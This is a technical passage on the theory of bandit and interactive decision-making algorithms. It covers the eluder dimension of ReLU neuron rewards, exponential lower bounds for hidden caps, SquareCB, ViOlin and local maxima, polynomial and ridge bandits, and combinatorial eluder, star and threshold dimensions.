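A large eluder dimension does not always mean a problem is hard. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) gives another example, minimising an unknown convex loss, where the dimension is exponential in d but the difficulty of exploration is only polynomial. Li also cites several works in which eluder-based guarantees are too loose. For the neuron with a bias, however, Dong and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs an exponential number of rounds.

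Their proof hides one cap among many and counts how many the learner can rule out. They assume that each trial tests at most one cap. This requires that the caps do not overlap, so their centres must be at least 2φ apart instead of φ. The number of caps then falls to about 2·(8ε)^(−(d−1)/2), or 5 × 10¹⁰ for d = 20 and ε = 0.01. Choosing the hidden direction at random from the whole sphere avoids this loss and gives a stronger result.

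Suppose the true reward is f_u, with u equally likely to be any direction. An input x earns a positive reward only if u lies within the angle φ of x, and the chance of this is at most ½·(2ε)^((d−1)/2). Until it gets a positive reward, the learner sees exactly what it would see if the reward were zero everywhere. Its list of trials up to that point therefore cannot depend on u. The chance that at least one of the first T trials succeeds is at most T times the chance for a single trial. So for any

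T ≤ (2ε)^(−(d−1)/2),

every algorithm has at least an even chance of having earned nothing at all. With d = 20 and ε = 0.01, this limit is about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ rounds, or some 440 years at a million rounds per second. It is half the number of eluder points that Shannon's argument guarantees.

The argument does not assume that the learner uses optimism, and it also holds when the observed rewards are noisy, as long as the noise doesn't depend on u. More computing power would not help, because a learner that could instantly find every function consistent with its data would still have only zeros to work with.

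Nearly all the rounds go into finding the first positive reward. With enough informative data, estimating the function would be easy. The neuron has 21 parameters, so the logarithm of its covering number at this accuracy is only on the order of 100. Inside the cap the reward is linear, so without noise, 21 well-placed observations there determine the weights and bias exactly.

Random exploration fails for the same reason. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives an algorithm for a class of ReLU networks that estimates the parameters from random inputs and then treats the problem as linear, with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. On a cap reward in 20 dimensions, its random inputs would almost certainly all return zero. The bias makes the region of positive reward this small, since a neuron without a bias gives a positive reward in half of all directions.

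### The regret exponent

The best action earns ε per round, so a learner that sees only zeros for T rounds has regret εT. Since this happens at least half the time, expected regret is at least εT/2 for every T up to the limit above. The most damaging cap for a given T is the tallest one that the learner still has an even chance of missing, with ε = ½·T^(−2/(d−1)). For this cap, the expected regret is at least

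¼·T^((d−3)/(d−1)).

Dong and colleagues state the exponent as (d − 2)/(d − 1), again because they treat the radius of a cap as ε instead of √(2ε). For d = 20, the corrected exponent is 17/19 instead of 18/19, still far above the 1/2 in a √T bound. With d = 20 and a trillion rounds, the cap has height 0.027, and any algorithm loses on average at least half of the reward it could have earned.

They also state that finding a good action takes at least order ε^(−(d−2)) samples. The corrected lower bound is of order ε^(−(d−1)/2). For noiseless cap rewards of known height, it cannot be much higher, because a learner can try a fixed list of directions whose caps cover the sphere, and about (2/ε)^((d−1)/2) directions, times a modest factor, are enough. For large d and small ε, this is far fewer than ε^(−(d−2)).

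In higher dimensions, the same problem arises even when the best reward is much larger than the ε in these examples. A neuron with u of length 1 and bias −1/2 has a maximum reward of 1/2 and gives a positive reward anywhere within 60 degrees of u. In 200 dimensions, this cap covers less than one part in 5 × 10¹² of the sphere, so by the same argument every algorithm has at least an even chance of receiving no reward in its first 2.7 trillion rounds.

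### Preferences between two inputs

Replacing rewards with preferences does not make the search much easier. If neither input in a duel lies in the cap, both have reward 0 and each wins with probability 1/2. A duel can test two inputs, which at most halves the number of rounds the learner needs for an even chance of trying an input in the cap, to about 7 × 10¹⁵ for d = 20 and ε = 0.01.

Even then, the learner would probably not notice. An input at the centre of the cap has reward 0.01, so it beats an input outside the cap in only 50.25% of duels. After 40,000 duels between the same two inputs, the standard error of the observed win rate is still 0.25 percentage points, as large as the difference from 50%.

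### The role of the flat region

Dong and colleagues note that squaring the ReLU gives a smoother reward but leaves the problem exponentially hard, so the ReLU's sharp corner does not cause the difficulty. The squared reward is positive on exactly the same cap, and a learner that misses the cap still sees only zeros.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU's flat region. Dong and colleagues point out that a strictly increasing activation with bounded derivatives turns the neuron into a generalised linear reward, for which algorithms with regret polynomial in d exist. With such an activation, every input gives some information about the weights, even where the slope is small. With a ReLU, inputs outside the cap give none because the slope there is exactly zero.

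Because finding the best action is infeasible in general, Dong and colleagues propose the easier goal of finding an approximate local maximum, an action where no small change improves the reward much. The number of samples their algorithm needs depends on the complexity of the reward class and not on the dimension of the action. But with a smoothed cap reward, every action in the interior of the flat region is already an approximate local maximum, and its reward is zero.

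## Neural rewards that are easy to learn despite an exponential dimension

Without the bias that confines its positive rewards to a small cap, a ReLU neuron is

f(x) = relu(⟨θ, x⟩),

and its eluder dimension is still exponential in d. However, a learner that may try any direction can find the best one in about 2d rounds.

### One neuron without a bias

Suppose the actions are all the unit vectors in d dimensions and θ is also a unit vector, so the best action is x = θ, with reward 1. The results below for this case come from direct calculation, not from a published theorem.

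To see that the dimension is exponential, look only at the actions x = (1, v)/√2, where v is a unit vector with d − 1 coordinates. All of them have the same first coordinate, so the weight on that coordinate acts as a bias. For a unit vector u and a small height h, take weights in the direction of (−(1 − h), u), scaled to length 1. The reward is then

c · relu(⟨u, v⟩ − (1 − h)),

with c slightly above 1/2. This is the cap reward again, on a sphere with one dimension fewer. The weights (−1, 0, …, 0) give zero on the whole slice and serve as the base function. With h = 2ε, each cap is just taller than ε, and the count from the previous section gives at least

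2·(4ε)^(−(d−2)/2)

independent actions. For d = 20 and ε = 0.01, that is 7.6 × 10¹². With β = 20, the eluder regret bound beats the trivial one only after about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ rounds.

The learning problem is easy because, as with the leaky ReLU, the rewards of x and −x differ by exactly ⟨θ, x⟩. Without noise, playing both directions along each coordinate axis reveals θ in 2d rounds, which is 40 for d = 20. Random actions work about as well because half of them give a positive reward, each positive reward gives a linear equation in θ, and d such equations determine θ.

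If the noise has standard deviation η, the learner can spread n exploratory rounds evenly over the same 2d actions. The expected squared error of its estimate of θ is then 4η²d²/n. If it plays the estimated direction afterwards, its loss per round is at most that squared error. Choosing n = 2ηd√T gives a total expected regret of at most 4ηd√T, the same order as for linear rewards. With d = 20, η = 0.1 and a million rounds, the learner explores for 4,000 rounds and its expected regret is at most 8,000, or 0.8% of the available reward.

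Optimism also does well here, at least without noise. In each round, the optimistic learner picks a weight vector that fits all the rewards so far and plays it as its action, since the predicted reward is then 1, the maximum. If the actual reward is zero, every later candidate must also give zero for that action, so every later action is at least 90 degrees away from it. In d dimensions, at most 2d vectors can be pairwise at least 90 degrees apart. If the reward is positive but below 1, it determines the component of θ along a direction that earlier positive rewards had not determined, which can happen at most d times. The learner therefore plays at most 3d suboptimal actions, or 60 for d = 20.

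Here, even the algorithm that the eluder bound applies to does far better than the bound. The bound has to cover a learner that keeps choosing actions on the slice, which no sensible learner does when it can choose from the whole sphere. If the slice were the entire action set, the learner would again be searching for a hidden cap, and every algorithm would need exponentially many rounds.

### Several neurons without biases

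*Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* treats rewards that are the sum of k such neurons. Its algorithm, OFU-ReLU, first plays random actions and fits a network to the rewards. Once each estimated weight vector is close to the true θᵢ, the learner knows which neurons are on for most actions. It then fixes this on-off pattern and treats the output of neuron i as ⟨θᵢ, x⟩ where the neuron is on and as zero elsewhere. This makes the reward linear in the unknown weights, with kd features, so the learner can use a standard optimistic algorithm for linear rewards.

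The fit may return −θᵢ instead of θᵢ. Since relu(z) = z + relu(−z), a neuron with the wrong sign differs from the right one only by a linear term, which a second set of kd features accounts for.

The fixed pattern can also be wrong for actions close to a boundary where some ⟨θᵢ, x⟩ is zero. The learner therefore avoids actions near the estimated boundaries, which is safe only if the best action x\* is not near one. The paper proves that ν, the smallest value of |⟨θᵢ, x\*⟩| over the neurons, is always positive. If x\* lay on a neuron's boundary, moving it a small distance s towards that neuron's θᵢ would gain reward in proportion to s, while the loss from the other neurons would be only of order s².

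The regret bound, up to constants and logarithms, is

k¹⁴·d³·max(1/ν⁸, d⁴) + k·d·√T.

The second term is what one would hope for. The first accounts for random exploration and is enormous. With one neuron, ν equals 1 and the term is d⁷, or 1.3 billion for d = 20. With ten neurons it is over 10²³. The direct calculation for one neuron needed only thousands of exploratory rounds, so much of the d⁷ probably comes from the proof having to cover every k.

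OFU-ReLU also requires ν as an input. A second version, OFU-ReLU+, starts with a guess and lowers it after each batch of rounds. In the paper's example settings, each batch is twice as long as the one before, but the guess takes 32 batches to halve. If the first guess is twice the true ν, the guarantee applies only after about 2³² times as many rounds as in the first batch. This delay does not depend on T, so the stated bound omits it as a constant.

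The theorem assumes that every θᵢ has length 1, that no two neurons are nearly equal or nearly opposite, that all output weights are 1 and that every direction is available. Some restrictions of this kind are unavoidable, as the paper acknowledges, given the exponential lower bounds of Dong and colleagues. Its experiments use 3 and 10 neurons over 1,000 rounds, and 20 exploratory rounds are enough for OFU-ReLU to beat a linear method and three versions of NeuralUCB, an optimistic algorithm for neural networks. All the experiments use d = 2, so they cannot show exponential growth in d and are weak evidence about large d.

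### Two actions in each context

In many problems, the learner receives a *context* each round, such as a patient or a user's prompt, and chooses among a few actions for it instead of searching for the best input. Regret then compares the learner's choice with the best available action in each context, so a cap that no context ever falls in adds no regret.

Suppose each context is a unit vector v in 20 dimensions and there are two actions. The safe action always pays 0.05, and the learner knows this. The risky action pays f(v), where f is either zero everywhere or a cap reward of height 0.1:

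f_u(v) = relu(⟨u, v⟩ − 0.9).

Suppose that f is zero. When a context arrives that is well separated from all earlier ones, a cap centred on it is still consistent with every reward the learner has seen. Under that cap the risky action would give a reward of 0.1, so an optimistic learner takes it and loses 0.05. It learns only that f has no cap centred there. At least 8.7 million contexts can be far enough apart for this to happen every time, for a total loss of about 437,000.

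These contexts can arise at random, without an adversary. In 20 dimensions, even the millionth random direction has at most an 11% chance of lying within a cap's radius of an earlier one, so an optimistic algorithm takes the wrong action in the great majority of the first million rounds. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* attributes such failures to the mismatch between fitting past contexts and predicting the current one.

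Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, avoid confidence sets altogether. Their algorithm, SquareCB, relies on a *regression oracle*, which is any method that predicts the reward of each action and updates its predictions after each round. If there are K actions and b has the highest predicted reward, SquareCB plays each other action a with probability

p(a) = 1 / (K + γ·g(a)),

where g(a) is the difference between the predicted rewards of b and a. It plays b the rest of the time. Researchers call this rule *inverse-gap weighting*, and the number γ controls how much the learner explores.

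Let E be the *regression error*, the sum over all rounds of the squared error of the prediction for the action played. Foster and Rakhlin prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret ≤ 4√(K·T·E) + 8√(K·T·log(2/δ)).

The eluder dimension does not appear in the bound, and a slightly simpler version for expected regret shows why. The expected regret in one round is the sum of three parts.

1. The learner sometimes plays actions that it predicts to be worse than b. Each of them costs g(a)/(K + γ·g(a)) in predicted reward, which is less than 1/γ, so together they cost less than (K − 1)/γ.
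2. The learner may overestimate the actions it plays. For any number z, z ≤ 1/γ + γz²/4, so this part is at most 1/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared error at the action played.
3. The learner may underestimate the best action a\* by some amount e. The same inequality, with γ·p(a\*) in place of γ, gives e ≤ 1/(γ·p(a\*)) + γ·p(a\*)·e²/4. If a\* is not b, the first term equals K/γ + g(a\*). The predicted reward of a\* is already g(a\*) below that of b, so this g(a\*) cancels and K/γ remains. If a\* is b, its probability is at least 1/K and the result is the same.

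The total is at most 2K/γ plus γ/2 times the expected squared error. Summing over the rounds and choosing the best γ gives an expected regret of at most 2√(K·T·E). An optimistic algorithm would need a confidence width to bound the third part. SquareCB's action probabilities instead balance two effects exactly. It can be badly wrong about an action only if it rarely plays that action, and it does so only if the predicted gap is large.

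For a finite class F, some regression oracle has E at most 2·log|F|, so regret is of order √(K·T·log|F|). Foster and Rakhlin show that this is the best possible rate for finite classes in general, and that the covering number determines the best general rate for infinite classes.

### How well a learner can predict a neuron

SquareCB does not determine how small E can be for a neural reward. For a single neuron without noise, a simple oracle is enough. It starts with the weight vector w = 0 and predicts relu(⟨w, x⟩). After seeing the true value y, it adds (y − prediction)·x to w.

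Suppose inputs have length at most 1 and θ has length at most R. The ReLU never decreases and its slope is at most 1, so if the prediction is off by e, the weighted sums ⟨w, x⟩ and ⟨θ, x⟩ differ by at least |e| in the same direction. Expanding the square shows that the update reduces the squared distance between w and θ by at least e². This squared distance starts at R² or less and cannot become negative, so the squared errors add up to at most R² for any sequence of inputs, regardless of its length or the dimension.

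The cap rewards in the two-action problem are covered too, with (v, 1)/√2 as the input and √2·(u, −0.9) as the weights, whose squared length is 3.62. SquareCB therefore has expected regret of at most about 16,000 over 8.7 million rounds, whichever function is true and whatever order the contexts arrive in. If the true function is zero, the oracle correctly predicts zero in every round. SquareCB then takes the risky action in about 0.45% of rounds and loses about 2,000, compared with 437,000 for optimism.

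Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks*, extend this prediction problem to larger networks, with an adversary choosing the inputs and the learner seeing the exact output after each prediction. For one neuron, they also give an efficient algorithm with constant total squared error. For a bounded network with k hidden ReLUs, they prove that some learner has a total error of order k²·log⁴d, regardless of the number of rounds. With noiseless rewards, SquareCB's regret would then be of order k·log²d·√(KT), even though these networks have exponential eluder dimension. For networks of depth L and width k, their bound is of order k^L up to logarithms.

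These results depend on the structure of the network and on the loss function. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that the total squared error can grow in proportion to the number of rounds for the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant in more than two dimensions. If the learner has to predict each output exactly and any miss counts as a loss of 1, even two ReLUs with a single input make the number of misses unbounded.

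The bound for several neurons guarantees that a learner exists, but not that it runs quickly. If Gap-ETH, a conjecture in complexity theory, is true, then for networks with two or more neurons, no polynomial-time learner that always predicts with a network from the class can keep its total error well below d.

The larger obstacle for bandits is that the outputs must be exact. Doron-Arad and colleagues leave open the case where the network fits the data only approximately. For one neuron, the simple oracle can handle noise by taking smaller steps, but the bound on its total squared error rises from R² to about 2Rη√T, and SquareCB's regret bound then grows like T^(3/4). A weighted average over a fine grid of possible neurons would reduce E to order d·log T and regret to about √(K·d·T), up to logarithmic factors. But the grid's size is exponential in d, so this is practical only when d is small.

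SquareCB also needs the number of actions, K, to be small. It suits a learner that picks one of four candidate replies to each prompt, but its bound is useless for a learner that can choose any direction on the sphere. Foster and Rakhlin have a version for actions in a ball that replaces K with the ball's dimension, but Dong and colleagues point out that it requires rewards to be linear in the action.

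### Actions that reveal the answer

In the earlier problem, a learner must find the one winning action, which gives a reward of 1, among N = 2²⁰ actions, or *arms*. The eluder dimension of this problem is N − 1. We can add 20 more arms, one for each binary digit of the winner's number. Each added arm gives a reward of ½ if its digit is 1 and 0 if its digit is 0, so a learner can identify the winner by playing each of them once. If the rewards are noisy, the learner repeats each added arm until its average reward is clearly closer to ½ or to 0.

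The eluder dimension is still at least N − 1. Whether an action is independent of earlier ones depends only on the functions' values at those actions, so the old sequence remains valid when we add new actions.

An optimistic learner does as badly as the eluder dimension suggests. Until it finds the arm with reward 1, some untried original arm could still have that reward, while the informative arms have reward at most ½. The learner therefore never plays the informative arms and searches the original arms one by one.

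Dong and colleagues give a similar example with linear rewards. If the rewards have no noise and only one of the d weights is nonzero, a learner can play an action that spreads its length equally over half of the coordinates and check whether the reward is zero. Repeating this on the half that contains the nonzero weight finds it in about log₂d plays, even though the eluder dimension is at least proportional to d. With s nonzero weights, they say the learner needs on the order of s·log d plays. For sparse linear rewards with noise, they cite a lower bound proportional to d, plausibly because an action spread over d/2 coordinates has only √(2/d) of its length in each, so a single nonzero weight produces a very small reward. The 20 informative arms avoid this problem because their rewards differ by ½ however large N is.

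In general, adding actions that never give more reward than the best existing one cannot make a problem harder, because the learner can ignore them, and it may make the problem much easier. But adding actions can never lower the eluder dimension. A measure that captures the benefit of added actions must depend on the most useful action available, as the decision-estimation coefficient does.

### Why a guarantee might still need the dimension

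Foster and colleagues' 2020 paper on instance-dependent complexity gives a reason to keep quantities like the eluder dimension. If the best action is always better than the others by some fixed gap, a learner may be able to stop exploring almost entirely, with regret that grows only like log T instead of the worst-case √T. Bounds that adapt to easy problems in this way do require quantities of the eluder type.

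The two-action problem shows why. Take n = 8.7 million well-separated contexts and present each one M times in a row. If the true function is the cap at a certain context, a learner that never takes the risky action during that context's block loses 0.05·M. An algorithm that guarantees an expected regret below M/40 for every cap must therefore take the risky action at least once in each block with probability at least 1/2. Until it does so, its observations are the same as if the true function were zero, so it must explore just as often in that case. Its expected regret when the true function is zero is then at least 0.05·n/2, or about 218,000. For large M, any regret bound of order log T is far below M/40, so this applies to every algorithm with such a bound.

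Foster and Rakhlin prove more generally that, even with a constant gap, no algorithm can guarantee regret that is both logarithmic in T and polynomial in log|F|. They note that optimism and Thompson sampling always achieve logarithmic regret when there is a gap, but their regret can be as large as the number of functions in the class.

SquareCB avoids the large initial loss, but it never stops exploring. When the true function is zero, SquareCB's total loss in the two-action problem grows like √T and reaches 218,000 after about 10¹¹ rounds.

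## Two-layer networks when the true reward is linear

A learner that considers a rich class of rewards can pay for that richness even when the true reward is simple. Dong and colleagues show this with a small class of neural networks and a linear true reward. The actions are all the unit vectors a in d dimensions, and the class contains the rewards

f(a) = ⟨θ₁, a⟩/64 + α·max(⟨θ₂, a⟩ − 31/32, 0),

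where θ₁ and θ₂ have length at most 1 and α lies between 0 and 1. The first term is linear. The second is a cap reward around θ₂, with height at most 1/32 and an edge at most 14.4 degrees from its centre. Because z = relu(z) − relu(−z), a two-layer network with three ReLU units can represent every function in the class.

In the true reward, α is 0 and θ₁ is a unit vector θ\*. The best action is θ\*, which earns 1/64. A learner that knew the reward was linear could find θ\* after d noiseless observations. But the eluder dimension of the class is exponential in d, even in the fixed-base version with the true reward as the base, because each cap gives a separate way to differ from the true reward.

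### The optimistic learner's search

The theorem assumes noiseless rewards, so the confidence set contains exactly the functions that match every reward observed so far. At first the optimistic learner looks for a reward of 3/64, the largest that any function in the class allows. An action a can earn this only if θ₁ and θ₂ both equal a and α = 1. Each failed attempt reveals one more component of θ\*, so within d + 1 rounds the learner plays θ\* or an action within 14.4 degrees of it.

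Suppose the learner has just played θ\*. It receives 1/64, the best reward available, but it had considered 3/64 possible. The observation rules out every cap that contains θ\*. A cap centred just too far away to contain θ\* could still give a reward of 0.046, so the learner switches from the best action to one about 14 degrees away, which gives 0.015. That rules out a few more caps, and the learner then tries one of those that remain.

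Every action the learner has tried is known to give a reward of at most 1/64, but an untested cap could still give more unless its centre is exactly opposite θ\*. The learner therefore plays a new action in every round until the caps around its past actions cover the sphere. In 20 dimensions, each action rules out less than two parts in 10¹² of the possible centres, so the search takes at least 6 × 10¹¹ rounds.

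The learner loses little reward early in the search, because the linear term makes caps near θ\* look most attractive and the learner works outwards from there. Testing the caps centred within 30 degrees of θ\* takes more than 600,000 rounds, and those rounds earn at least 86% of the best reward. Later, testing the caps on the opposite half of the sphere takes at least 3 × 10¹¹ actions that each earn less than a quarter of the best reward.

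These figures come from direct calculation. Dong and colleagues state the theorem as a lower bound of order 2^d on the number of rounds the optimistic learner needs to find a nearly optimal action, but the learner finds one within about d rounds. It then keeps searching for exponentially many rounds, so the theorem holds as a statement about regret.

### Whether optimism is to blame

Dong and colleagues conclude that optimism explores too aggressively, but the learner does not know that α is 0. If α were 1, the hidden cap would contain a better action, and the best reward would typically be about 1/32, twice what θ\* earns, because most directions in 20 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to θ\*.

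As with the single neuron, an algorithm that guarantees to find such a cap must search just as long when the true reward is linear, because it cannot tell a linear reward from one with a cap it has missed. Suppose an algorithm finds every cap on the half of the sphere opposite θ\* with probability at least 1/2. When the true reward is linear, it must play, on average, at least 1.6 × 10¹¹ actions that earn less than a quarter of the best reward. This is half the minimum for the optimistic learner, so most of the searching comes from combining this class with a guarantee of global optimality.

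Optimism does affect when the learner loses reward, because it makes the learner search in every round, even if T is far too small for the search to succeed. With a million rounds, the chance of finding a randomly placed cap is less than two in a million. A learner could instead play θ\* in 99% of rounds and search in the rest. It would take 100 times as long to find a cap, but in the linear case it would lose only about 1% of the reward in the meantime.

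### Settling for a local maximum

As with the single neuron, Dong and colleagues' remedy is to look only for an approximate local maximum, an action where the reward's slope is at most ε and its upward curvature in any direction is at most a constant times √ε. *Local regret* compares the learner's reward in each round with the reward of the worst approximate local maximum.

Their algorithm, ViOlin (Virtual Ascent with Online Model Learner), does the following in each round.

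1. An *online learner*, a method that updates its predictions after every observation, produces a probability distribution over the models in the class.
2. ViOlin plays the action with the highest predicted reward, averaged over this distribution.
3. It measures the slope and curvature of the true reward at its previous action, along two random directions. To do this it tries three more actions extremely close to the previous one and compares the rewards.
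4. The online learner scores each model by its squared errors on the rewards of the last two actions, the slope and the curvature.

ViOlin adds no bonus for uncertainty. If the previous action was not near a local maximum, a model with the right slope and curvature at that action also predicts a better action nearby. ViOlin then chooses an action with a predicted reward at least as high. Up to the model's errors, the true reward therefore rises by order ε² in every such round. This cannot happen often because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

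A single random direction is enough to test the slope, because the average squared error along a random direction, suitably scaled, equals the squared length of the error in the whole gradient. Measuring the whole gradient would take about d observations, so using a random direction instead keeps the dimension of the action out of the bound.

The bound depends instead on the *sequential Rademacher complexity* of the losses in step 4. Let s₁, …, s_T be fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let an adversary choose each data point zₜ after seeing the earlier flips. The complexity is

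R_T = max E[ max over ℓ of Σₜ sₜ·ℓ(zₜ) ],

where ℓ ranges over the losses, one for each model, and the outer maximum is over the adversary's strategies. It measures how well some function in the class can match random signs. For N functions with values between 0 and 1, it is at most √(2T·log N). With one prize hidden among a million actions, this is about 5.3√T, although the eluder dimension is about a million.

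The difference arises because an online learner has to predict only the rewards of actions that ViOlin plays. It can predict all of these correctly and never find out about a cap elsewhere. Its total squared error is at most of order R_T, so its total error over T rounds is at most of order √(T·R_T). Dividing by the gain per round gives a local regret of order

√(T·R_T)/ε².

Dong and colleagues apply this to two-layer networks with smooth activations, where the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most 1. Here R_T is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, so local regret is of order T^(3/4)/ε². If the cap in the earlier class has a smooth edge and the true reward is linear, θ\* is the only local maximum on the sphere, so finding a local maximum finds the best action. If the true reward instead has a cap far from θ\*, ViOlin may stay at θ\*, lose half the reward in every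 round and still have no local regret.

The method also needs exact rewards, because noise would hide the tiny differences in step 3. No algorithm can avoid this limitation entirely, since Dong and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise, even an approximate local maximum can take a number of samples proportional to d to find, for a linear class whose log size is only about log d. Preference feedback is random even when the rewards are exact, so ViOlin's guarantee does not cover duels.

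Every local maximum is global for linear rewards, for a single unit with a strictly increasing activation, and for a two-layer network whose output weights are all negative and whose activation is increasing and convex over the relevant range. This last network is concave in the action, so it has one peak and no hidden caps. For this case, Dong and colleagues obtain ordinary regret of order T^(7/8) when the reward includes a penalty on long actions. For linear rewards from a class of N functions, the rate is T^(15/16)·(log N)^(1/16), with no dependence on d. This rate is very slow: ignoring constants and the factor in N, average regret per round falls to a tenth only after 10¹⁶ rounds, while a bound of d√T reaches that level after 40,000 rounds when d = 20.

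### Leaky, smooth and deep networks

Other activations, such as leaky ReLU, lead to the same search. Two leaky ReLU units can reproduce an ordinary ReLU, so they can form the cap. Two more can form the linear term, because subtracting a leaky unit's output at −z from its output at z gives a multiple of z. Four leaky units can therefore represent every reward in the theorem's class.

Smooth activations have no completely flat region, but with large weights they come close enough. Consider

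f_u(x) = tanh(31·(⟨u, x⟩ − 3/4))

in 200 dimensions, for unit vectors u whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/2. Shannon's argument gives at least 5 × 10¹² such vectors. The function f_u is almost +1 at u and within 4 × 10⁻⁷ of −1 at all the others. Even over 5 × 10¹² points, the squares of these small differences add up to less than 1. With a constant reward of about −1 as the base, every one of these points is independent of the rest at ε = 1.

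A deep network can do this without large weights. Passing 2·(⟨u, x⟩ − 3/4) through ten successive tanh units, doubling each output before the next, gives about 0.96 at u and a value within 3 × 10⁻⁷ of a constant near −0.96 at the other vectors. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' conjecture about deeper networks, at least if the number of layers can grow in proportion to d.

If the weights and the number of layers stay fixed as d grows, this construction fails, but smooth units can still cancel each other's linear parts. For a smooth activation g and a small number h,

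g(b + hz) + g(b − hz) − 2g(b) ≈ h²·g″(b)·z².

With z = ⟨u, x⟩, this is a quadratic reward. Adding more units can cancel more terms and leave a multiple of z^p. For two random unit vectors in d dimensions, z is about 1/√d, so the square of z^p is about d^(−p). An independent sequence can therefore contain roughly d^p random directions at a scale that does not shrink with d.

### Polynomial rewards

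A polynomial of degree p is linear in about d^p features, so for fixed p its eluder dimension is at most of order d^p, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is far smaller than an exponential one but often much larger than the number of unknown weights. For example, a network with 20 inputs and three units with activation z⁴ has 60 input weights, but a linear representation needs 8,855 features, one for each product of four inputs with repeats allowed.

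Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Gradient-based Algorithms for Non-concave Bandit Optimization*, show that without noise a learner can find the best action using roughly as many actions as there are free parameters, a number often proportional to d. The learner plays random actions, solves the resulting polynomial equations for the weights and then computes the best action. They also prove that optimistic algorithms need on the order of d^p actions.

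With noise, the learner has to gather information gradually. Take the reward ⟨θ, a⟩² with a unit vector θ. A random action earns about 1/d, so with noise of size 1 each observation carries information of order 1/d². Learning d components at that rate would take d³ rounds, which agrees with the eluder regret bound of √(d³T). But Huang and colleagues point out that once the learner knows k components, it can choose actions that carry about k times as much information. The total is then

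d²·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d),

or about d²·log d. For d = 20 this is about 1,400 rounds instead of 8,000, ignoring constants.

The algorithm improves its guess by playing small random variations of it and averaging them, weighting each by its reward. For quadratic rewards, this average points closer to the best direction than the guess did. The regret is of order d√T, which matches the lower bound in d and T and refutes earlier conjectures that √(d³T) was the best possible.

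Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits*, study ridge rewards g(⟨θ, a⟩), where g is a known function, θ is an unknown unit vector and actions have length at most 1. They divide learning into a *burn-in period*, which ends when the learner finds an action whose inner product with θ is at least 1/2, and a later phase about as hard as a linear problem. For g(z) = z³, the best possible regret after T rounds is of order d³ + d√T once T exceeds d³. In 20 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret grows in proportion to T for about 8,000 rounds and then barely grows until about round 160,000.

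For g(z) = z^p with p at least 2, the best burn-in time is of order d^p. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the optimistic algorithm needs order d^(p+1), at least if it breaks ties badly. Its confidence radius β is of order d. Early actions have inner products of about 1/√d with θ, so each adds only about d^(−p) to the sum of squared differences used to rule out wrong values of θ. This sum exceeds β only after about d^(p+1) rounds, and until then the algorithm makes no real progress. A better algorithm tests small changes to its action and keeps those that raise the reward, so its signal gets stronger at every step.

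Here optimism causes the extra rounds, because another algorithm with the same global guarantee needs fewer by a factor of d. Rajaraman and colleagues show that an algorithm that receives only a regression oracle's estimates and a bound on the oracle's total error can also need order d^(p+1) rounds. SquareCB is of this type. A particular oracle might do better, but proving this would require more than its error bound.

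Gradual improvement works for polynomials because the reward changes slightly even far from the best action. In *Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Non-convex Optimization under Kurdyka-Lojasiewicz Condition*, Yu, Wang and colleagues study smooth rewards under a more general condition of this kind. In its usual form, it requires the slope at every action to be at least a fixed multiple of some power of the reward still to be gained. Their search-based algorithm has a better rate than the standard gradient-based method. A matching lower bound shows that its dependence on accuracy is optimal in low dimensions. A cap reward violates the condition everywhere outside the cap, where the slope is zero but there is still reward to gain.

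## Yes-or-no classes, the star number and the threshold dimension

Some reward functions take only two values, such as 1 for an acceptable reply and 0 for an unacceptable one. Two such functions either agree at an input or differ by 1, so for any ε below 1, agreeing to within ε means agreeing exactly, and the definition no longer depends on ε. This version is called the *combinatorial eluder dimension*. Unlike the dimension of a network with bounded weights, it can be infinite even for very simple classes.

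### Three patterns

The tables below, which follow Li and colleagues, show sequences of length 6. Each row is an input and each column is a function. An entry is 0 if the function agrees with a fixed base function on that input, 1 if it differs, and ? if it may do either.

An eluder sequence:

| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | ? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
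| x₃ | ? | ? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | ? | ? | ? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₅ | ? | ? | ? | ? | 1 | 0 |
| x₆ | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 1 |

A star:

| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A threshold sequence:

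| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₆ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The combinatorial eluder dimension is the length of the longest eluder sequence, in which each function fⱼ agrees with the base on all inputs before xⱼ and differs from it at xⱼ. The *star number* is the size of the largest star, in which each function differs from the base at its own input and at none of the others. The *threshold dimension* is the length of the longest threshold sequence, in which each function agrees with the base up to some point and differs from then on. For a class, each number is the largest value over all base functions in the class.

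A star and a threshold sequence are two ways of filling in the question marks, so neither the star number nor the threshold dimension can exceed the eluder dimension.

### Searching and predicting

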